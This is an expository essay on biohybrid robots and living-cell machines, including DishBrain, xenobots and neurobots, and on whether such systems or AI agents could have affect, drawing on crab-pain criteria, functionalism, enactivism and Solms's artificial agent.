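The bacteria in an EcoBot supplied current to a machine whose other parts were all artificial. Other robots use living cells to move or steer, and xenobots and Anthrobots consist entirely of cells. Cells die without food and suitable surroundings, so these machines are vulnerable to damage that a fresh battery won't repair. The proposal for feeling machines called for that kind of vulnerability. But a robot with living parts may do nothing to keep them alive.

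### Swimming with borrowed muscle

*A swimming robot actuated by living muscle tissue* (Herr and Dennis, 2004) describes a robot with two muscles taken from frogs. An onboard microcontroller stimulated the muscles electrically, and the robot could start, stop, swim straight and turn in a circle with a radius of about 40 centimetres. The stimulation followed a preset pattern that did not depend on how the muscles responded.

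In 2016 Park and co-workers built a ray-shaped robot controlled by light instead of wiring. They grew rat heart muscle cells on a soft body with a gold skeleton. *Engineering control circuits for molecular robots using synthetic biology* explains that they first printed a pattern of fibronectin, a protein that guides the cells' growth, so that the cells lined up like the muscles of a real ray. The single layer of muscle could only pull the fins down, so the springy skeleton presumably raised them again when the muscle relaxed.

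The researchers engineered the cells to make a protein that opens a channel in the cell membrane under blue light. Calcium then rises inside the cell, which makes it contract. According to *Synthetic biology as driver for the biologization of materials sciences*, the ray swam forward when both sides were lit. Lighting one side made only that fin beat, so the ray swam in a curve. A person could steer it through a labyrinth by choosing which side to light.

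The experimenter steered the ray with a lamp, whereas Grey Walter's tortoise, which also responded to light, scanned the room and changed course by itself. The ray swam in a salt solution with added glucose, which fed its muscle cells. Because the glucose was all around it, steering well did not get the cells more food.

*Biohybrid Soft Robots Powered by Myocyte*, a review of robots driven by muscle cells, includes a 2022 fish that runs on human heart cells and that its makers describe as swimming autonomously. Heart muscle suits this purpose because it can beat without a nerve signal, so the tissue itself can set the rhythm. The fish differs from the ray in this respect, but beating steadily does not involve choosing where to swim.

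### A fungus at the controls

Muscle cells are difficult to maintain. *Sensorimotor control of robots mediated by electrophysiological measurements of fungal mycelia* (2024) lists short life spans, sensitivity to the environment and strict culture conditions as reasons living tissue is still far from practical in robots. The Cornell University team used a fungus instead. Victoria Webster-Wood, an engineer who was not involved, told Ferrari (*Watch this fungus control a robot*, 2024) that mycelium seems easier to keep alive in a robot than mouse muscle, so it might suit longer missions.

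Mycelium is the network of threads from which mushrooms grow. Anand Mishra, who led the work, grew it from a king oyster mushroom kit and let the threads wrap around electrodes. Abrams reports in *WIRED WITH MUSHROOMS* that Mishra spent nearly three years working on the connection between fungus and electrode so that it would pick up the fungus's signal without the noise.

The mycelium produces small voltage spikes. A computer detects them and converts them into commands for the motors of a four-wheeled robot or the valves of a soft one with five legs. When the researchers shone ultraviolet light on the mycelium, its signals became stronger and the robots changed their gait or speed.

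Robert Shepherd, a senior member of the team, told Hunt, in *Robot controlled by a king oyster mushroom blends living organisms and machines*, that "mushrooms don't really like light" and that the robot can speed up or move away from the light. The engineers decided what a strong signal would make the robot do, so moving away doesn't necessarily mean that the robot is carrying the fungus to safety. They could have programmed it to drive towards the lamp, and the mycelium would presumably have produced the same spikes at first.

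Reversing the program this way would be a good test. After Di Paolo swapped his simulated robots' sensors, they gradually learned to approach lights again. If the fungus's signals also changed until the robot left the light again, that would be evidence that the fungus was steering. The spikes alone are weak evidence of anything like a nervous system. Andrew Adamatzky, who builds computers out of fungi, told Hunt that nobody knows for sure how fungi produce them, and that essentially all living cells produce something similar.

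A later project, *Mycoelectronics*, uses a printed layer of living mycelium as a heat sensor. Warmth changes the fluid-filled compartments inside the fungal cells, which alters how well the network conducts electricity, and a circuit can use this change to trigger a muscle. The network repairs itself after damage, and the sensor works again. The artificial heat sensor on the robotic arm described earlier could trigger a similar reflex but could not repair itself. In both cases, the circuit that the engineers built determines the reflex.

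### Neurons that play Pong

Researchers have connected cultured neurons to robots and simulated bodies for more than two decades, and Steve Potter's group was among the first. *An Overview of In Vitro Biological Neural Networks for Robot Intelligence* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reviews the learning, memory and robot control that such systems have shown. The best-known recent example is DishBrain, in which neurons control the paddle in a simplified version of the video game *Pong*.

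Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*, grew cells from mouse embryos or human stem cells on chips covered in electrodes, typically with 800,000 to a million cells on each. Eight electrodes signalled the position of the game's ball by which of them pulsed and how fast, from 4 to 40 times a second. The program also recorded activity in two other regions of the culture, using one to move the paddle up and the other to move it down.

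A dish of neurons has no obvious reason to hit a ball, so Kagan and colleagues relied on the free energy principle, the theory that a self-organising system acts to keep its sensory input predictable. After a hit, all the electrodes pulsed together, 100 times a second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable pulses, and the ball then restarted in a random direction. If the theory is right, the culture's activity should change so that it misses less often.

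The researchers compared the first 5 minutes of each 20-minute session with the last 15. Rallies became longer with both mouse and human cells, but not when the chip held no cells, when a culture moved the paddle without receiving information about the ball, or when random noise moved the paddle. In the last 15 minutes, both kinds of culture outperformed all the controls. The human cells had started out worse than the empty chip, so part of their improvement only made up for a poor start.

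The reported p-values, one of which is below 10⁻¹⁸, make the evidence look stronger than it is. The tests seem to treat every session as independent, but sessions with the same culture are not, and the 138 sessions with human cells came from only 11 cultures. The learning was also short-lived. Cultures showed no robust improvement from day to day and seemed to start over in each session.

A second experiment varied what happened after a miss.

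| Condition | After a miss | Did rallies lengthen during the session? |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Unpredictable pulses, then a restart in a random direction | Yes |
| Silent | No pulses for the same length of time, then a random restart | Not significantly |
| No feedback | The ball bounced and play continued | Not significantly |

Later in the session, cultures in the stimulus condition did best, and those in the silent condition did better than those without feedback. Information about the ball was therefore not enough for the cultures to learn. Kagan and colleagues write that learning also requires a "motivation", which they identify as the reduction of uncertainty.

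They also mention a simpler mechanism. Strong, regular pulses after a hit might stabilise the connections between neurons, and irregular pulses after a miss disrupt them. If so, the culture would resemble Ashby's homeostat, whose connections changed at random after a failure and stayed the same after a success. The homeostat improved without being motivated to avoid uncertainty. The silent condition is harder to explain this way, because those cultures received no irregular pulses but still did better than the ones without feedback.

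In 2025, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* compared how much practice DishBrain's cultures and deep reinforcement learning programs need in order to learn. This comparison does not show whether either of them feels anything.

### Two meanings of "sentience"

Kagan and colleagues define sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Their cultures have a good claim to sentience by that definition, since the cultures' activity changed in response to stimulation and their play improved. Battle's mobile homeostat would probably qualify too, because it responded to light and changed its own connections when the light was wrong.

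In ethics, the word usually means the capacity to feel, especially pleasure or pain. The paper defines the word in its introduction but also uses it in its title, where readers will naturally take it in the ordinary sense. Other scientists objected to the word in the journal that had published the experiment.

The choice of word has also affected later discussion. *Playing Brains* treats "silicon sentience" as an ethical challenge, and *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* asks whether such cultures could have conscious experiences. This is a legitimate question about human neurons in a dish, whether or not they can play *Pong*. The game doesn't help much to answer it, since a few lines of code can play better and nobody thinks the code feels anything.

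Kagan and colleagues stated their definition and kept to it, and using a technical definition is not a mistake. But "adaptive behaviour" would have described the same results without suggesting that a miss is unpleasant for the neurons.

### Bodies made only of cells

Xenobots are named after the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*, whose embryos supply their cells. Researchers at Tufts University and elsewhere introduced them in 2020. The researchers included Josh Bongard, who had earlier worked on the four-legged robot that modelled its own body.

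A computer designed the first xenobots. It simulated bodies made of frog skin and heart cells in different arrangements and selected shapes likely to do something interesting, such as move forward. Researchers then built the best designs by hand from living cells. The heart cells made the xenobots move, according to *Extracellular Vesicles-Based Drug Delivery Systems*, a medical review that considers xenobots as possible drug carriers.

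Later xenobots took shape without a designer. If someone cuts a piece of tissue that would have become skin from the top of an early frog embryo, the piece curls into a bowl and closes into a ball within about half an hour. By the third day it has grown cilia, tiny beating hairs that push water along, and it starts to swim. It lives for about 9 or 10 days without food, using the yolk in its cells.

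The makers of xenobots disagree on what the word means. In Blackiston, Kriegman, Bongard and colleagues' *Biological Robots* (2023), Blackiston avoids the word because he considers it nontechnical, while Levin uses it for a proto-organism that forms by default. Bongard defines a xenobot as "a particular set of trajectories through frog attractor space", or roughly, one of the ways frog cells can develop. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* similarly points out that the genome that normally produces a tadpole can, unchanged, produce a xenobot.

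*AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics* describes an experiment in which researchers cut xenobots about halfway through with a scalpel. Cells moved towards the wound, its edges contracted, and within 15 minutes the xenobots were closed balls again. None died. Unlike the walking robots that recovered from losing a leg, the xenobots restored their bodies. It is less clear whether each body was regulating its shape as a whole. Cells that each pull on their neighbours could produce a similar result without anything that represents the ball, much as a disturbed drop of water becomes round again.

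Xenobots can also make copies of themselves. If researchers scatter loose frog stem cells in the dish, the swimming xenobots gather them into groups, which develop into new xenobots. *Mind the matter* describes the new ones as similar to the old in form and abilities. This process is more like the modular robots helping other bars form a tetrahedron than a bacterium dividing, because the parent contributes movement but no material, and people have to supply the cells. A person could presumably get the same result by pushing the cells together with a pipette.

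Anthrobots show that this ability to form new bodies extends beyond frogs and embryos. *Motile Living Biobots Self-Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* (2023) used cells from the windpipes of human donors. The cells had spent four to eight decades in a flat lining, but in culture, without a scaffold or genetic changes, they formed small bodies that swam using cilia.

In *The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots* (2025), Gumuskaya, Davey and colleagues followed these bodies from formation to death and found that they too can heal themselves. The team also found that the cells' epigenetic age, an estimate based on chemical marks that change as people get older, fell markedly when the cells formed an Anthrobot. This drop is not evidence about what, if anything, an Anthrobot experiences.

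### Giving frog cells a nervous system

In 2026, Fotowat, O'Neill and colleagues reported a kind of xenobot with nerve cells, the neurobot, in *Engineered Living Systems With Self-Organizing Neural Networks*. Cells from the top of a frog embryo turn into nerve cells if they are kept apart for three hours or more. The researchers separated cells from about 50 embryos for that long, let them clump together, and put the clumps inside fresh pieces of tissue that would become skin, before the pieces had closed.

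The implanted cells became neurons. They grew branches through the body and towards its surface, and imaging showed that they were active. No two neurobots had the same wiring. Neurobots were larger than xenobots without neurons and tended to be longer, but had the same life span.

Fotowat and colleagues filmed both kinds for 30 minutes. The two covered similar distances at similar average speeds, but the neurobots spent less time idle and took more complex paths. The researchers measured complexity by counting the distinct rhythms in a path, so a xenobot that swam in a constant circle scored 1 and one that stayed still scored 0.

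The differences in idleness and complexity both had p-values just under .04. The researchers compared at least six measures of movement, so one or both results could be due to chance. They also made a third kind of xenobot, with implanted cells that had not stayed apart long enough to become neurons. Its paths were somewhat more complex too, though not significantly, so neurons may not explain the whole difference.

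A drug that causes seizures in animals gave clearer results. It made the paths of 14 of 16 ordinary xenobots simpler, while the paths of most of the 16 neurobots became more complex. The difference between the groups was significant, which suggests that neurons influence the drug's effect. But the ordinary xenobots have no neurons, so the drug must also affect other cells.

The neurons may have changed movement without controlling it from moment to moment. Neurobots with denser nerve growth had fewer ciliated cells for their size, and a body with its cilia in different places will swim differently even if its neurons are inactive. Researchers have not shown that nerves control the cilia in tadpole skin, so such control would be new in neurobots. Fotowat and colleagues could not test for it by matching neural activity to movement, because the neurobots kept rotating out of the microscope's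 focus. They made flatter neurobots to avoid this, but these tended to move less.

Neurobots also had more active genes for vision, including several for light-sensitive proteins, so they might be able to sense light. If they can, experimenters could use light to test whether the neurons guide movement.

### Is metabolism enough for affect?

Some philosophers and scientists trace affect to metabolism. They argue that things can be good or bad for an organism because its metabolism can fail. The philosopher Hans Jonas saw metabolism as the beginning of an organism's concern for its own existence. The psychologist Arthur Reber has gone further and argued that even single cells are sentient.

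If metabolism were enough for affect, an ordinary xenobot would have affect, and so would the skin it formed from while that skin was still part of the embryo, and a scrap of human skin in a dish. Most people find this hard to believe, but nobody has a test that shows a xenobot feels nothing.

General anaesthesia is better evidence against the view. A person under a general anaesthetic still metabolises but, as far as anyone can tell, usually feels nothing. A defender could say that the person's cells still feel even though the person does not. But then the cells' metabolism would not explain why the person is hungry or in pain when awake, which a theory of affect is supposed to explain.

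It is also unclear what part of a xenobot would feel, if not the whole, since each of its cells metabolises separately. *AggreBots* (2025) describes cilia-driven bodies that researchers configure by joining modules of living tissue. If each module had feelings, the joined body might have one set or several. Metabolism alone does not determine which, because every cell metabolises either way.

Defenders of the metabolic view could accept that xenobots have something like a mind, but a very simple one. Michael Levin, whose group makes xenobots, told Grow by Ginkgo in 2020 that the group studies "basal cognition", by which he means the ability of living things at every scale, from molecular networks to swarms, to make decisions, learn and store memories. *Wetware network-based AI* (2026) presents an interpretation of xenobots as evidence that cognition can exist without a nervous system.

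This makes the conclusion seem less strange, but it concerns cognition rather than affect. A homeostat also "decides" when to change its connections, and hardly anyone concludes from this that it minds being disturbed. Abramson and Levin (2021), in *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning*, want researchers to test organisms like xenobots for learning, memory, decisions and anticipation. Good results would show that tissue without nerves can do more than most people expect, but not that an organism that learns about a harmful event also suffers from it.

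A stricter version of the view would require an organism to act in ways that sustain its metabolism. Egbert's claim that living things do not stay within their limits passively points in this direction, as does Di Paolo's work on autonomy. A xenobot swims, but it does not eat, so swimming uses up its yolk without getting it any more. If only behaviour of this kind counts, xenobots do not qualify, and the defender can exclude them without mentioning neurons. (If healing a wound counts too, they are back in.)

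Bacteria easily meet the stricter requirement, because many swim towards food and build their own bodies from it. The requirement therefore still leaves a hard case, which is now a single bacterium instead of a ball of frog cells. Reber would welcome this result, but Damasio would not.

Damasio's position suggests a third reply, that metabolism is necessary for affect but not sufficient. An organism also needs a nervous system that represents the state of its body and helps to regulate it. The heart-cell ray, the fungal robots, ordinary xenobots and Anthrobots do not meet this requirement because they have no neurons. DishBrain has neurons but no body to regulate, and people supply its cells with nutrients whether or not the paddle hits the ball. Kagan and colleagues also could not give the culture proprioception, the sense of the body's own position. Neurobots come closest because they have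 both neurons and a living body, but nobody has shown that their neurons respond to wounds or to the amount of yolk left.

This is the most plausible of the three replies, but it makes the role of metabolism less clear. If the nervous system's regulation of the body makes a living thing feel, the defender has to explain why an artificial network that regulated a vulnerable machine could not do the same. Every creature known to feel is alive, but each also has a nervous system, so the defender cannot tell from these creatures whether life, the nervous system or both matter.

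Researchers could bring DishBrain closer to the requirement by making the culture's glucose supply depend on its play. The neurons could then sustain their own metabolism by moving the paddle, and would begin to starve if they kept missing the ball. This would still be an odd sort of body, and the experimenters would have chosen the link between hitting a ball and getting food. But anyone who thinks feeling needs living neurons with something to regulate would have more reason to worry about that culture than about the one Kagan and colleagues trained.

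## Did any of these machines give evidence of affect?

The table compares all ten cases. Several cases cover more than one machine, so some rows describe only the main ones.

| Case | What it regulates | Who or what set the limits | Does failure physically harm it? | Does it learn? | Does it maintain or make its own parts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby's homeostat | Positions of four magnets | Ashby | No | It keeps random settings that work | No |
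| Walter's tortoises | Battery charge, by way of light | Walter | A flat battery stops it | Only with the CORA circuit | No |
| Robots with two needs | Charge in Brussels; simulated energy and hydration in the Nao | Designers | A flat battery stops it; a simulated death does not | No | No |
| Robots with artificial hormones | Mostly simulated energy, warmth and damage | Designers | No | Mostly not | No |
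| Kismet | Drives for company, toys and rest | Designers | No | No | No |
| Agents that learn from deficits | Simulated needs such as energy | Designers | No | Yes | No |
| Robots that recover from damage | Walking speed, or the accuracy of a self-model | Designers | No, though the earlier damage is real | Yes | No, they work around the damage |
| Feeling machines, as tested in software | The network's own learning rate | Designers | It learns worse until someone resets it | Yes | No |
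| EcoBots and Truss Links | Charge in an EcoBot's capacitors | Designers | An EcoBot loses its power supply if its bacteria die | No | Truss Links swap ready-made parts, with an operator's help |
| Robots and organisms made from living cells | The cells' own chemistry | Evolution | Yes, the cells die | DishBrain's neurons did, briefly | Yes, the cells do |

People chose the limits for every machine except those with living cells. The machines that learned most about meeting their needs had simulated bodies, so failure did them no physical harm. Xenobots and cultured neurons can starve, but researchers have not seen them do anything that brings them food.

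When an animal goes hungry, its body suffers damage. It also learns where to find food and builds new tissue from what it eats. None of the ten cases combines all three, but this is evidence against feeling only if feeling requires the combination. Scientists are similarly unsure whether crabs and octopuses feel, and they have developed tests to investigate.

### How scientists look for pain in a crab

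To judge whether a crab feels pain, biologists look for behaviour that a reflex would not explain, such as giving up something valuable to avoid harm. They can't ask the crab, and pulling away from something harmful isn't enough evidence, because a reflex can do that without any feeling.

Another sign is wound-tending. *Why Protect Decapod Crustaceans Used as Models in Biomedical Research* describes an experiment in which researchers brushed acid or caustic soda onto one antenna of a prawn. The prawn rubbed that antenna against the tank wall and repeatedly pulled it through its pincers, so it evidently registered where it had been harmed.

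Researchers also test for learned avoidance. In *Shock avoidance by discrimination learning*, 90 shore crabs in a brightly lit tank chose between two dark shelters, one of which gave them a shock every five seconds. Over ten trials, the crabs increasingly chose the other shelter. When the researchers turned some crabs round before a final test, those crabs typically walked to the shock shelter, so they had learned which way to walk rather than what the safe shelter looked like.

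Researchers can offer an animal a painkiller or an anaesthetic. If the animal learns to seek out the drug only when it is injured, it seems to want relief.

The best-known tests of trade-offs used hermit crabs, which live in empty snail shells and rarely leave one without another to move into. *Changing priorities about protective shelters* (Elwood, 2025) reviews this work, much of it Elwood's own. In one experiment, crabs received a shock inside their shells every two seconds, each stronger than the last. Crabs in a preferred kind of shell stayed until the shocks reached 17.7 volts on average, compared with 14.99 volts for crabs in a less preferred kind. If leaving were a reflex, the kind of shell should have made no difference.

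In a later experiment, the shocks increased by one volt every ten seconds, up to 25 volts. In water that smelled of a predator, 41 per cent of the crabs left their shells, compared with 80 per cent in water that smelled of a harmless animal and 95 per cent in water with no added smell. The crabs seemed to weigh the shocks against the danger outside. But a very concentrated harmless smell also kept crabs in their shells, so part of the effect may have come from strong smells in general.

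The shocks also had lasting effects. Elwood and Appel gave crabs weaker shocks, and most of the crabs stayed in their shells. When a new shell appeared, the shocked crabs approached it sooner and were more likely to move in. Another experiment found similar changes a day after the shocks. Elwood writes that these results are consistent with pain but do not prove it.

A team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch combined such tests into eight criteria in LSE's *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (2021). Four concern the nervous system:

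1. The animal has nociceptors.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
3. It has nerve pathways that connect the two.
4. Painkillers, anaesthetics or the body's own signalling chemicals change how it responds to harm.

The other four are trade-offs, wound-tending, learning by association, and seeking pain relief when injured.

The team graded its confidence that each group of animals meets each criterion, and counted high confidence on at least three criteria as substantial evidence of sentience. It had high confidence on five for true crabs, which it called strong evidence, and on seven for octopuses, which it called very strong. Hermit crabs and their relatives reached three, but trade-offs were not among them because the team had only medium confidence on that criterion, despite Elwood's experiments. The team had high confidence that octopuses seek pain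 relief. Its confidence was very low for every group of crabs, which meant that the evidence was weak, not that crabs had failed the test.

### Robots that would pass

Several of the machines would do well on the behavioural tests. The Nao traded food against drink because its program combined each deficit with the strength of the matching cue. The Lego prey robot gave up food for the safety of its nest, and "healing" there was a crude form of tending an injury. One of the electronic skins becomes more protective after damage. The tortoise with the CORA circuit learned to steer away at the sound of a whistle that had accompanied kicks.

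None of the researchers tested whether a machine would seek pain relief, but Keramati and Gutkin's agent would need only a small change to pass such a test. A programmer could give it a damage variable and a substance that lowered its estimate of the damage without repairing anything. The agent would learn to take the substance when it was damaged. It would have no reason to take the substance when undamaged, because there would be no deficit to reduce.

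The hermit crabs' average results are even easier to reproduce. A program could do it with one rule, leaving the shell when the voltage exceeds a value set for that kind of shell. With values of 17.7 for one kind and 14.99 for the other, the program would match the crabs' averages exactly. To copy the effect of the predator's smell, it could stay put at random 59 per cent of the time. Hardly anyone would think this program was in pain.

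### Why the same behaviour counts for less in a robot

Behaviour is evidence of feeling only if it is more likely in a creature that feels than in one that doesn't. Suppose someone thinks hermit crabs are equally likely to feel pain or not, and expects to see trade-offs with a probability of 0.8 if crabs feel pain and 0.4 if they don't. After seeing the trade-offs, that person should raise the probability of pain from one-half to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or two-thirds. The Nao's equation guarantees that it will make trade-offs, so their probability is 1 whether or not the robot feels anything, and seeing them should not change anyone's estimate of whether it does.

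This doesn't show that the Nao feels nothing. If biologists understood a crab's nervous system well enough to predict all its choices, they would learn nothing more from its behaviour either, but the crab might still feel pain. They would have to ask whether a nervous system that works that way produces feeling. People can already ask the same question about the Nao's program.

Trade-offs are stronger evidence of affect in crabs than in the robot, even though evolution built them into crabs much as engineers built them into the robot. Roboticists often add a mechanism because it makes a robot behave like an animal, which is enough to explain the resemblance. Evolution favoured crabs that survived and reproduced, and convincing biologists that they had feelings didn't help them do either. Crabs also share more with people than behaviour, including nerve cells that respond to injury, and people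 know from their own experience that activity in such cells can lead to pain.

Using several tests helps less with robots than with animals. In Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI*, Birch accepts that a system could meet any single criterion without being sentient. With animals, he therefore looks for many different signs, as a doctor looks for several symptoms. Finding all the signs together would be surprising in an animal without feelings, but not in a robot whose designers had worked from the list. The designers could even build rough counterparts to the features the nervous-system criteria require, with a damage sensor for a nociceptor and an artificial hormone that changes the response to harm.

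Birch has written mainly about a related problem with language models. He points out in IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think* that a language model, unlike a mouse, may have learned from its training text what people find persuasive. Researchers have adapted the hermit crab experiment to language models, according to Scientific American, partly because they distrust what the models report about themselves. Kismet didn't learn from such text, but its designers gave it facial expressions they knew people respond to.

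### Braitenberg's vehicles

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg argued that it is much easier to invent a mechanism that produces a behaviour than to work out the mechanism by watching the behaviour. In his 1984 book *Vehicles*, he imagined a series of simple machines. One has two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, and each sensor drives the motor on its own side. When a lamp is on the left, the left wheel turns faster and the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp. If the builder crosses the two wires, the vehicle turns toward the lamp and speeds up until it hits it.

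Braitenberg described the first vehicle as afraid and the second as aggressive, though he knew that they differed only in their wiring. Someone who saw only their movement would have to choose among countless possible mechanisms, and he thought that such an observer would tend to imagine one more complicated than the real one. The people who felt sorry for Neal and Timmis's spinning robot had the same difficulty, as did de Latil when he found Elsie's moods feminine.

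His point also applies to animals. A crab's trade-offs may come from something nearly as simple as the one-rule program, and Elwood's measurements alone cannot rule this out. It therefore makes sense that half of Birch's criteria concern the nervous system.

Behaviour is not necessarily better evidence of affect because it surprises a machine's designers. Nobody planned for the trapped robot to spin, but its equation fully explains the spinning. The tests would be more informative on machines with living neurons, because nobody yet understands how DishBrain's cultures learned or what the neurons in a neurobot do. If a wounded neurobot came to prefer water containing a local anaesthetic, and an unwounded one did not, the preference would be hard to dismiss as something its makers had built in. Researchers would first have to rule out that the drug had kept the wounded neurobot there just by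 slowing its cilia.

### Functionalists and the right architecture

When people understand how a machine works, the argument over whether it has affect has to be about its mechanism. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its role in a system, whatever the system is made of. Aaron Sloman, Ron Chrisley and Matthias Scheutz apply this to affect by asking which states a given architecture makes possible.

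Arbib and Fellous summarise Sloman's three-layer scheme. The reactive layer produces immediate actions. The deliberative layer represents possible futures or explanations and compares them. The third layer, which Sloman calls meta-management, monitors and evaluates what goes on inside the system. He adds an alarm that can quickly redirect all three. A creature with only the reactive layer and an alarm could be startled, but it would also need the deliberative layer to dread tomorrow. When someone can't stop dwelling on a humiliation, their third layer repeatedly fails to redirect their thoughts.

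Kismet probably comes closest on this view, because its response to a threatening toy worked something like an alarm. It lacked the other two layers, which compare possible futures and monitor the system's own processing. Laurencon and colleagues' agent predicted the effects of its actions on its deficits, but it had no alarm and did not monitor its own processing.

Functionalists have a strong argument that organisation matters. If a surgeon replaced each of a person's neurons with a device that responded in exactly the same way, the person would still complain of hunger and look for food. It would be strange if the hunger had disappeared without making any difference to them. But this argument concerns a copy of a whole human brain, and a three-layer diagram leaves out nearly all of that detail. A chess program compares possible futures. If an engineer added an alarm that interrupted it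 when the processor overheated and a monitor that timed each move, few people would conclude that it was afraid of overheating. Sloman and his colleagues could reply that the layers have to interact in particular ways, but then they would need to say which interactions produce feeling.

### Enactivists and systems that make themselves

Enactivists such as Di Paolo, Froese and Tom Ziemke start from what a system has to do to exist. A living cell exists only because it keeps rebuilding itself, whereas a robot remains the same object when switched off. In 2009 Froese and Ziemke proposed that an artificial agent with its own perspective must generate its own identity and actively regulate its interactions with the world to stay viable.

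The bacteria in an EcoBot meet both requirements, but the robot around them does not. Of the things researchers built, a xenobot comes closest, because its cells make their own parts. However, its behaviour doesn't keep it going, since swimming brings it no food. Di Paolo's simulated robots had the reverse problem, since they recovered from inverted vision but would have continued to exist even if they hadn't.

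This position explains why the set points in the table seem arbitrary. Nothing about Kismet required it to have company, whereas a bacterium's need for food follows from what it is. But sugar can matter to a bacterium even if it doesn't feel hungry.

It is also unclear why self-production should be necessary. An artificial heart keeps a person alive although the body did not make it and cannot repair it. If engineers replaced more organs, and eventually parts of the brain, the person would produce less and less of their own body. Enactivists would have to say that at some point nothing could matter to the person, even if the person still protested against being switched off. Functionalists would say that only the organisation counts, so the two sides would disagree about whether to believe the protest.

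### Solms's uncertain agent

Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, is trying to build an artificial agent that feels. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) argues that feelings evolved for situations in which reflexes fail. Breathing is normally automatic, but an animal that only keeps breathing in a burning building will suffocate. It has to try something new, and a feeling of suffocation that grows or fades lets it judge each attempt before it is too late.

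Solms and colleagues give feelings three features. A feeling is good or bad from the animal's own point of view. Each feeling also has its own quality, because one need can't stand in for another. If an animal scored 8 out of 10 for both overheating and suffocation, and tried only to reduce the total, it could cool down and still suffocate. The animal also feels only the need that has priority, so a speaker may not notice a full bladder until the lecture is over. Solms and colleagues claim that any state with all three features is a feeling.

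Solms and colleagues' agent has three needs and a simulated body. It uses limited signals from its body and surroundings to infer which need is most pressing and which plan would meet it. Its beliefs are probabilities, so it can be more or less confident that a plan will work. The researchers think that changes in this confidence are the physical basis of affect.

In PRISM's *Mark Solms* (2025), a podcast interview, Solms said his team's agent lived in a grid world where the location of resources changed over four seasons. It could climb a hill to find out which season it was. His team was also making a virtual-reality version so that people could move through a similar world and report what they felt. He expected the agent to pass some of the core tests within three to five years, and he planned to give it a robot body once the computational problems were solved.

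One of those tests comes from research on zebrafish, which learn to prefer the part of a tank where they have received drugs such as cocaine or morphine. The drugs have no nutritional value, so the fish seem to return for the feeling. In an informal poll at a 2024 conference on non-human consciousness, experts voted this the most convincing single test. Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would behave similarly if signals that used to mean food no longer did. As of September 2026, they had published the prediction but no result.

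They concede that passing would not be decisive, because a program with a faulty sensor could pass too. Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 agent would probably pass already. It estimates the value of food by taste, so it would keep returning to a place that supplied calorie-free sweetener. Of the ten cases, it comes closest to what Solms has in mind, because its estimate of what its body is getting can be wrong, but it has no measure of its confidence in that estimate.

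It is not clear that adding such a measure would produce feeling. Solms and colleagues contrast their agent with a "zombie" that has no felt uncertainty and stops visiting the "cocaine" as soon as it detects the lack of nutrition. A sceptic would imagine a different zombie that calculates the same uncertainty as their agent and behaves identically, but feels nothing. Solms and colleagues reply that a system with this mechanism must have a point of view, since it has access only to its own signals and inferences. But a robot vacuum cleaner that estimates its position from unreliable sensors also has access only to its own signals and inferences.

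The argument about separate needs has a similar gap. Gadanho's controller tracked energy, welfare and activity separately, and nobody took this as a sign that each had its own feel. Solms and colleagues also say their current agent does not observe or represent its own uncertainty, which mainly drives it to look for information. This makes it harder to see how the agent could feel uncertain.

Solms and colleagues write that a wrong inference moves their agent toward "its own oblivion", but for now that oblivion is an event in a program, like the deaths of the Lego robots. They cite the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who links consciousness to life, as accepting that a robot with real needs for energy and physical integrity could be conscious. The passage they quote is about physically embodied robots, so it doesn't yet apply to their agent.

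Solms wants experts to agree on the tests in advance, so that critics can't change the standard after the agent has passed. This is a fair request, but a critic who agreed to every test could still reasonably ask, after the agent passed them all, why its mechanism should produce a feeling.
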